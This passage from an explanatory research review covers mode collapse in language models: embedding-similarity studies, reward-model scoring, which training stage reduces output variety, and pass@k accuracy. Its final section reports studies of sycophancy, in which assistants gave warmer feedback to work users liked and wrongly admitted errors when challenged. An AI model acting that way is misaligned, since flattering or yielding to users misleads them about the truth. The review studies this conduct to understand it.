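A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. For each model and query, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over pairs of the 50 answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection, nearly always to different queries, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

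Answers from different models were almost as similar, with most pairs of models averaging 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. The paper gives the range as 71% to 82%, but these are cosine similarities, so 82% doesn't mean that two models share 82% of their words or ideas.

Some wording matched exactly. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the identical motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", but they come from the same company, so their match is weaker evidence of convergence across the industry.

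Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each query and picked out the 50 most similar. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average they came from about eight, so different models' answers overlapped a good deal. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so answers from the same model still tended to be more alike.

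### The similarity of different ideas

Answers to different queries score only 0.1 or 0.2 on average, which makes them a weak baseline for judging an average of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a blurb for an invented religion and a description of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, two texts that share no topic, vocabulary or format. Two people answering the same question would also score well above 0.2.

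A harder comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among the answers of 43 of the original models. They had Claude Fable 5 sort answers to 15 prompts by main idea, and separately used clustering algorithms to group the embeddings for 50 prompts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
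|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p, a sampling method meant to add variety. With ordinary sampling, the shares were at least as high.

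Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas therefore exceed 0.8, so two answers can score above that threshold without making the same point. But same-prompt pairs in general exceed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains after the reanalysis. This comparison may still understate how alike the outputs are, because the different ideas also came from models. If all models use much the same format and phrasing for a given prompt, that shared style raises the similarity scores of even their different ideas. Human answers to the same prompts would show how large this effect is.

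Two models can also have the same average similarity score even if their answers vary in different ways. Suppose 80 percent of one model's answers use the same idea and the rest each use a different one. Two random answers then share an idea 64 percent of the time. If pairs that share an idea score 0.86 and other pairs score 0.70, the average is about 0.80. A second model that always used the same idea, but worded it more freely, could also average 0.80. Only the first model would ever give a user other ideas, and a user who asked it ten times would probably see at least one.

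### Time is a river

Jiang and colleagues' main example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers of 25 models and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The plot used principal component analysis to show only the two directions in which the vectors representing the answers vary most. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 topics, the top two directions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation, so answers that look close together on such a plot may be far apart in the directions it omits.

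They also checked the content directly by collecting 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and having Claude Fable 5 list what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Many other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 132 answers offered several metaphors. In the original data from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2 percent of answers, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent.

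The answers don't form two clusters, then, but this correction hardly makes the models look more original. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the variety as an effective number of images:

N = exp( − Σ p log p )

Here p is each image's share of the total. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river and N was 1.86, which is less variety than an even split between two images (N = 2). Many of the rarer images came from five models that tended to answer with a list of options.

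The topic of time also favoured the hivemind claim, because it drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for about 48 percent of the answers that Claude could classify.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying a human habit or exaggerating it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they left the submissions out of the comparison.

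The embeddings were also a poor guide to the number of ideas. When the prompt told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the pooled embeddings' spread more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Claude found more of these answers impossible to classify, so the true change is uncertain.

A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the text that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The original caption said the metaphors form "just two primary clusters", while the new one describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". The revision also says that the comparison with random pairs is "not a matched baseline". The original argued that solutions in training were needed because min-p failed to restore variety, while the revision treats sampling methods and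 training as parts of a broader approach. Schaeffer and colleagues had objected that min-p has not been shown to increase variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. The main measurements are the same in both versions, and the reanalysis reproduced one of them with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805.

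### Reward models and equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give similar scores to different answers that are equally good. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare the answers in each of 500 pairs. They then used rank correlation to measure how well three kinds of automatic score matched the average human rating: the outputs of six reward models, the ratings of AI judges, and how predictable each answer was to 56 language models. A rank correlation of 1 means that a score put the answers in the same order as people did, and 0 means no relationship.

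| Answers | Reward models | AI judges | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 120 with most disagreement | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 60 with most disagreement | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 30 with most disagreement | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.11 |

The pairwise comparisons gave a similar result. The six reward models' correlations with human preferences averaged 0.20 over all 500 pairs and 0.09 over the 70 percent of pairs on which people disagreed most.

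Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give quite different scores to answers that people consider equally good on average, and that this pushes a trained model towards one of them. With a small β, even a slight error in the scores could have this effect. The researchers didn't train any models on these rewards, so they haven't shown this happens in practice.

Part of the drop in the table also occurs because the most disputed answers tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which leaves few differences for any score to predict. For example, if 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is 3. The same problem affects a test on answers of similar quality. When Jiang and colleagues selected the 40 percent of answers with the closest average ratings across the whole collection, the reward models' correlation fell to 0.10. When they selected similar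 answers within each query, which keeps the differences between queries, it fell only to 0.30.

The result also depends on how one measures disagreement. Jiang and colleagues ranked the answers in the table by entropy, which is highest when ratings are spread evenly over the scale. They also tried ranking answers by the share of raters who did not choose the most common rating. By that measure, the reward models' correlation was 0.36 for the 120 most disputed answers and 0.38 for the top 30, slightly higher than for the full set. They nevertheless describe their findings as consistent across methods. A correlation based on only 30 answers also has a standard error of nearly 0.2.

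The result for all 750 answers is more secure. Reward models predicted people's average ratings only moderately well, and slightly worse than how predictable the text was. This fits the idea that raters like familiar text, though the study didn't control for clarity or correctness.

### Counting repeated answers

When answers are short, researchers can measure how alike they are by counting repeats. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers asked GPT-4o, now an old model, for random choices, repeating each request 200 times. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97 percent of calls.

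Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, could not have fixed this. In some tests, the log-probability of the most likely option was at least 14 higher than that of the second most likely, which means odds of more than a million to one. Sampling divides this gap by the temperature. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85, so the temperature would have to be near 17, and OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

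The researchers also had GPT-4o answer opinion polls as people described by six traits, such as age, education and political party. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 percent of the pairs of person and question. Real people who share those traits would often disagree.

Models from five other families also repeatedly chose a favourite number between 1 and 100, but the favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1, so each model differed from most of the others. Strong optimisation alone wouldn't make two models share a favourite, because they would also need similar starting points or similar rewards. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping training data or text written by one another's models, but they didn't test either possibility.

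Names in fiction give another simple count. If p(a) is the share of characters with the name a, the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name is:

C = Σ p(a)²

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes an experiment in which 20 models wrote stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, the chance that two names drawn at random from a model's stories would match, called the collision probability, averaged 7.3 percent. A model choosing evenly among about 14 names would repeat them at the same rate. Banning the most frequent names made the models overuse new ones.

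### Comparisons with people

A random-number test has a known right answer, but for most tasks the natural standard is how much people vary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes this comparison by dividing a model's collision probability by the human one:

R = C(model) / C(people)

An R above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that C is 0.5, and a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The model's C is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, so R is 0.68 / 0.5, or 1.36.

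The researchers gave four small models questions from three large opinion surveys and asked them to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. They compared the results with the answers of at least 60 real people from that group. At the median, people gave 1.6 to 2.9 times as many effective choices as three of the models did. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, came closest to the human level. The other three did worst on the World Values Survey, the only one of the surveys that covers many countries.

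The results were different for programming, where the two Gemma models were again less varied than people but both Qwen models were more varied. The lowest ratio was 0.74. Each model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the researchers compared their structure with that of programs people had submitted to coding sites, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names. Because whole programs rarely match exactly, they measured average structural similarity instead of collision probability.

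The human programs had all passed the sites' tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from wrong solutions. Still, a model that fails in many different ways has not collapsed onto one answer, so turning a language model into an assistant doesn't inevitably make it repetitive.

For longer creative writing, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work that found a seven- to ninefold gap in plot diversity between human and model stories. It also cites a finding that the gap between people and models depends on the task, so no single figure can describe how much less varied models are than people.

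### Repetition and tone

Similarity scores and collision probabilities compare answers with each other, so they provide evidence about mode collapse but not about whether a model sounds flat or cautious. For example, 50 press releases about 50 different products could all be dull and still have a fairly low average similarity.

Some of the most repeated material is lively rather than cautious. About one in six of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected called time a pickpocket. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a classification that divides overused language into character names, sensory clichés such as "a shimmer of light", intensifiers such as "profoundly", and formulas such as "It's not X, it's Y". Most of these are meant to be striking, and a reader might like one the first time but tire of it when it turns up in every story.

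Similarity scores would also not reveal a model's habit of recommending a balanced approach to every policy question, because they would mostly reflect the different subjects of the answers. To detect that habit, researchers would have to check whether each answer takes a position where the evidence supports one.

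## At which stage of training variety is lost

To narrow down which stage of training makes a model repetitive, researchers can sample from copies of the model saved after each stage. If the answers become alike during supervised fine-tuning, before training uses any reward, then maximising a reward can't be the direct cause. In the model family researchers have followed most closely, most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning and from preference training with DPO. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards reduced variety only slightly on average, although an older experiment found a large loss under RLHF.

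### A collapse without reinforcement learning

The 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about text-davinci-002, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Besides the stock answer about bugs, it described a test in which the model had to give a random whole number from 0 to 100. The model strongly favoured 97, while untuned GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When the author rewrote the opening of the answer about bugs, the model's continuation usually still ended with the claim that each individual must decide whether bugs are real.

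OpenAI later explained that, instead of using RLHF, it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Ratings therefore still affected which answers the model imitated. If a model writes two answers equally often, and labellers rate one of them 7 on 60 percent of occasions and the other on 40 percent, the filtered examples contain the two in a ratio of 60 to 40. This shifts the balance far less than RLHF at β = 0.1, which can turn a 60/40 preference into a 98/2 split. But the post's author suspected that some of the samples came from RLHF models, in which case text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits.

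In March 2023 a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested the successor model text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It didn't collapse to 97 on the original prompt, and over four prompts the reply found no consistent tendency for the base model to be less predictable than the tuned ones. The reply also looked at a story that text-davinci-002 had kept ending by having the narrator leave. An untuned GPT-3 model did the same in six of ten attempts. (The test used a low sampling temperature, which makes any model more repetitive.)

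A commenter under the reply disagreed, having found that text-davinci-003 wrote only "hopelessly Hallmarkesque" poems, while text-davinci-002 had easily varied its subjects and forms. The commenter suspected a problem with the measurements, which were of how predictable the next word was. Every story can end at a wedding party even if each word before it is hard to predict, so detecting that kind of sameness requires comparing whole answers.

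### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made this comparison with summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model, on about 120,000 posts with summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the fine-tuned model and from the same model after RLHF. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post shared many more word sequences and were much closer in meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict each other, hardly changed.

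To test whether the model also wrote similar summaries of different posts, the researchers took one summary of each post and compared them. By this measure, RLHF reduced variety only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model produced summaries at least as varied as the fine-tuned model's on the measures of wording and meaning, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred them to the RLHF summaries. Selecting summaries with a reward model can therefore improve them without making summaries of different posts more alike.

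This doesn't fully separate the reward model from the reinforcement learning, because best-of-16 is also a weaker form of optimisation. Its KL divergence from the starting model can't exceed log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, and RLHF has no such limit. The main comparison also left best-of-16 out of the test on repeated summaries of the same post, where RLHF reduced variety most.

When Kirk and colleagues increased β, the weight of the KL penalty, the summaries of each post became both less varied and worse. This fits the theory of maximisation badly, because a heavier penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model. These policies were probably some way from the optimum that the closed-form solution describes. In a separate test on general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts and RLHF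 models write longer answers.

Kirk and colleagues started from the fine-tuned model, so their comparison shows how much variety RLHF removed, but not how much fine-tuning had already removed.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the base model. They used Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes a copy from every stage of training. Three lines of models descend from the same base:

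- **Think** models reason in writing before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
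- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, and ignored the written reasoning. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much each training stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

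| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

By a related measure, the base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers in 16 attempts, while the finished Think and Instruct models gave about 1.8. Varied wording could hide this loss in stories, where the score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, but the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

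The −38 for Instruct combines two changes, because the developers trained Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model. Variety first fell to 38 percent of the base level, then rose to 62 percent with training on the broader examples. Imitation can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it, depending on what the model imitates. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss mainly to its having only two teachers. That is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they contained reasoning, and the researchers didn't train models that differed only in the number of teachers.

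DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 23 points, more than a third of what remained at that stage. Since DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF, this is evidence that training on preferences reduces variety. The effect was larger on some tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fine-tuning reduced Instruct's variety by 8 points and DPO reduced it by 48. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a similar finding by Liu, who traced collapse on this benchmark to DPO and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety. In the Think line, however, fine-tuning removed 66 points on TruthfulQA and DPO only 13, so the stage that removes the most variety can differ between lines.

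Reinforcement learning made little difference to variety on average, but GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a clear exception. In the Instruct line, DPO raised variety on these problems by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. Accuracy rose only from 77 to 80 percent, so the loss wasn't simply due to fewer mistakes. The average distance between correct solutions also fell, from 0.137 to 0.074. A checker gives all correct solutions the same reward, and this training had no KL penalty, so the drop is consistent with the feedback that Sinha and colleagues described, in which common answers crowd out equally good rare ones.

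### How much the RL-only models show

The 93 percent for RL-Zero is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning on a scalar is harmless, because on many tasks this training hardly changed the model. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97 percent for Think and Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety in stories but didn't become better writers. On GSM8K they were right on 50 to 61 percent of attempts, close to the base model's 56 percent and far below Think's 93 percent.

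The loss of variety was also larger than average on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, where the RL-Zero model trained on a general mix of tasks kept only 49 percent of the base model's variety. Its answers improved, however, with the judge preferring them to the base model's 77 percent of the time.

An example from programming suggests that large gains from reinforcement learning don't always require a large loss of variety. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, solved 67 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval at the first attempt, compared with 2 percent for the base model. Its correct programs still differed from one another in structure about as much as the base model's few correct ones did.

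The reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines used verifiable rewards, so these results are weak evidence about training on a reward model. A checker doesn't score prose higher for being familiar, and its score doesn't combine the opinions of people who disagree. The two studies are therefore compatible, since Kirk and colleagues found a loss of variety when RLHF maximised a reward model's score, while Karouzos and colleagues found little average loss when training maximised a checker's score. The study by Karouzos and colleagues also covers only one family of fairly small models, with a single published model for each stage, so small changes such as Think's gain of 4 points may be due to chance.

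Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' reasoning before they answer narrows the answers, by making the models skip it. They concluded that variety didn't recover on any task, but their own figures show that it did for summaries of Reddit posts, where the average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The judge preferred these summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5 percent of the time, down from 38 percent, so much of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

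### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83 percent of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on the Python problems in MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval.

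By this measure, nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of errors. But the base model solved so few of those problems that the comparison covers only a small and probably easy selection. Embeddings made for ordinary sentences may also miss differences between programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs, the average distance between them fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct, a considerable loss of alternative solutions.

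No checker can sort stories or opinions in this way. In story writing, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but some of the variety measured in the base model may have been text that strayed from the prompt. The judge strongly preferred the later stories, which suggests that many of the lost ones were poor. On PRISM, which includes questions about contested values, Think and Instruct each kept only 22 percent of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can't show which points of view disappeared.

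### Accuracy over many attempts

In mathematics and programming, a narrower range of answers can cost accuracy when a user or program can make many attempts and check each one. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is:

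pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a varied model solves each of two problems on 20 percent of attempts, while a narrowed model always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the narrowed model solves 50 percent of the problems on average and the varied model solves 20 percent. With 16 attempts per problem, the varied model solves an average of 97 percent at least once, while the narrowed model stays at 50 percent.

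Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues that found this reversal in real models. Base models outperformed versions trained on verifiable rewards when each had many attempts per problem. The Olmo 3 results allow a smaller test. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, then the percentage solved within 16.

| Benchmark | Base model | Instruct before RL | Instruct after RL |
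|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (MATH) | 50.0 / 75.6 | 51.4 / 81.6 | 70.8 / 81.2 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 20.5 / 50.3 | 23.0 / 54.9 | 42.6 / 63.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 23.9 / 54.0 | 32.9 / 53.6 | 37.8 / 53.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 1.6 / 14.0 | 73.3 / 97.0 | 81.2 / 98.2 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10.0 / 28.5 | 8.2 / 20.8 | 8.1 / 19.6 |

In algebra, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by 19 points but barely changed the share of problems solved within 16 attempts, so the model became much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In geometry, it also solved more problems within 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning can do more than make existing successes more frequent. The base model leads clearly only on TruthfulQA, and nearly all of that gap opened before reinforcement learning began. The reversal that Yue and colleagues found may appear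 only with far more than 16 attempts, so these results don't rule it out.

A base model's success over hundreds of attempts can also overstate its ability. If a model has a 1 percent chance of guessing a short numerical answer correctly, it has a 92 percent chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. The checker accepts the correct number even if the reasoning behind it makes no sense.

Variety also matters if nobody can check the attempts and the user takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, this kind of vote over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, while Think gained only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly all the same. Think also had far less room to improve, but the same pattern appears when accuracy is equal. In algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were each right about 49 percent of the time. Voting added 15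 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model, and the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied.

### Elias in the training data

Reinforcement learning may cause some of the variety loss in supervised fine-tuning, because fine-tuning examples often come from models already trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, learned to reason this way. A model that imitates such a teacher can pick up its narrow habits without receiving a reward itself. The undated commentary *Generative AI mode collapse* claims that ChatGPT's text is now so common in training data that even models without RLHF imitate its sameness, but it offers no measurements. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on a teacher's answers from before its reinforcement learning, and another copy on its answers from afterwards.

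Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace the source of one habit, models' reuse of the same words in stories. They asked four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for 20,000 stories, using only bare requests such as "Write a story." At least one of eleven stock words, including Elias, Elara, clockmaker and lighthouse, appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. About half had a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels.

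The researchers then searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four whose data they could inspect. The stock words were rare in its pretraining text. About 3,050 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, or roughly 4 percent, contained one of the words. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0 percent of the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data.

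If the model had reproduced the mixture of stories in this data, about 4 percent of its own stories would have used the stock words. Strong optimisation could explain the difference even if raters only mildly preferred stories with those words. By the closed-form solution, at β = 0.1, a type of story can go from 4 to 88 percent of the output if raters prefer it to the alternatives 63 percent of the time.

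But the stock words' share of the relevant examples could be much higher than 4 percent. Many of the training stories are fan fiction or answer other specific requests, so they offer little guidance on what to write when a user asks for any story at all. Hamilton and Mimno found the stock words concentrated among generic stories. However, the list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor", so some of the 3,050 stories probably have nothing to do with the pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes this study as tracing the pattern to its source documents, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain the model without those stories, and they conclude that the words' frequency in the data can't explain the habit. They suggest instead that training may favour harmless stories over those with adult content or copyrighted characters, and leave this for later work.

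The results of Karouzos and colleagues make DPO unlikely to be the main cause. On story prompts, the Think line lost 56 points of variety in supervised fine-tuning, 6 in DPO and 1 in reinforcement learning. Most of the narrowing therefore happened in the stage where the stock words were rarest in the training data. Those prompts were more specific than "Write a story", though, and the distance between embeddings doesn't show what the stories had in common. Neither study counted the lighthouses in stories from each saved copy of the model, which would show when the habit begins.

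## Whether training on approval makes models agree with users

A rater might understandably favour an answer that agrees with the user. Researchers have found signs of this preference in human ratings, and optimisation can magnify it. Optimisation can also make a model less sycophantic, because reward models score correcting the user above agreeing on many prompts. In three families of small open models, most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training began.

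### What raters' choices rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave a poem or an argument warmer feedback if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

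To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices it was not fitted to, about as many as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's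 chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Both became rarer still when the conversation scored by the preference model included a request for truthful answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

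In a last experiment, on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction higher when it came with an explanation than it scored the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer won 45 percent of the time. This was a severe test, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's belief, so they made some of these choices because good writing fooled them, not because they wanted agreement.

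### When optimisation increases agreement

The same preference model had increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition for which of these happens. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, so that the average of A is the probability of agreement. Since the best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), the probability of agreement after training is:

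E*[A] = E₀[ A · exp(r/β) ] / Z, where Z = E₀[ exp(r/β) ]

E₀ means an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting probability, E₀[A], leaves:

E*[A] − E₀[A] = Cov₀( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with the reward weight under the starting model. If the starting model agrees with probability p, and the average weight is m₁ for agreeing answers and m₀ for correcting ones, their covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

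Suppose the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time, β is 0.1, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. If the correcting score is 0, the weights are e⁵, or about 148.4, for agreement and 1 for correction. Z is then 0.3 × 148.4 + 0.7 × 1, or 45.2, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 147.4, or 31.0. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a rise of 0.68, so agreement goes from 30 to about 98 percent. If agreeing answers score 0.5 lower instead, agreement falls to about 0.3 percent. A 0.5 lead means that raters prefer the higher-scoring kind of answer 62 percent of the time, so in this example a mild preference is enough to make the model sycophantic almost always or almost never.

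Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, and argue that this effectively eliminates the rise in agreement. With strong optimisation, that holds only if the starting model very rarely agrees. In the same example, a model that starts by agreeing once in 1,000 answers ends up agreeing 13 percent of the time, while one that starts at once in a million stays below 0.02 percent.

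Optimising harder can also reverse the effect on agreement, because average reward predicts the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth is excellent and scores 2. Agreeing answers then average 1 and correcting answers 0.2, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 30 to 42 percent. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, nearly all answers are excellent corrections and agreement falls to 0.02 percent.

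### From raters to the reward

Optimisation magnifies a tilt that is already in the reward. In RLHF, the tilt comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because a comparison of two agreeing answers doesn't show whether agreement is better than correction. For each such mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by the average log-odds:

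B = average of log( P / (1 − P) ) over mixed pairs

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the difference in reward, so agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing answers beat corrections 65 percent of the time, but the other fifth are so fawning that they win only 5 percent. Agreeing answers then win 53 percent of mixed comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09 because the fawning answers' strongly negative log-odds outweigh the mildly positive log-odds of the rest.

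Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, people who rate answers to their own prompts should give more biased ratings than independent raters, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that they do.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. An AI grader rated how far each answer validated the user's claims.

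| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is reasonable because users are often right, so the cases where they are wrong are more informative. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions, so the conjecture predicts its large margin, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be a test.

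Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable answers is too weak and uneven to support the simple claim that human feedback trains models to flatter users. In HH-RLHF, however, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time, excluding ties. That preference is about as strong as the one Zhang and colleagues found for typical text, and strong optimisation would magnify it just as much.

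### Testing the prediction

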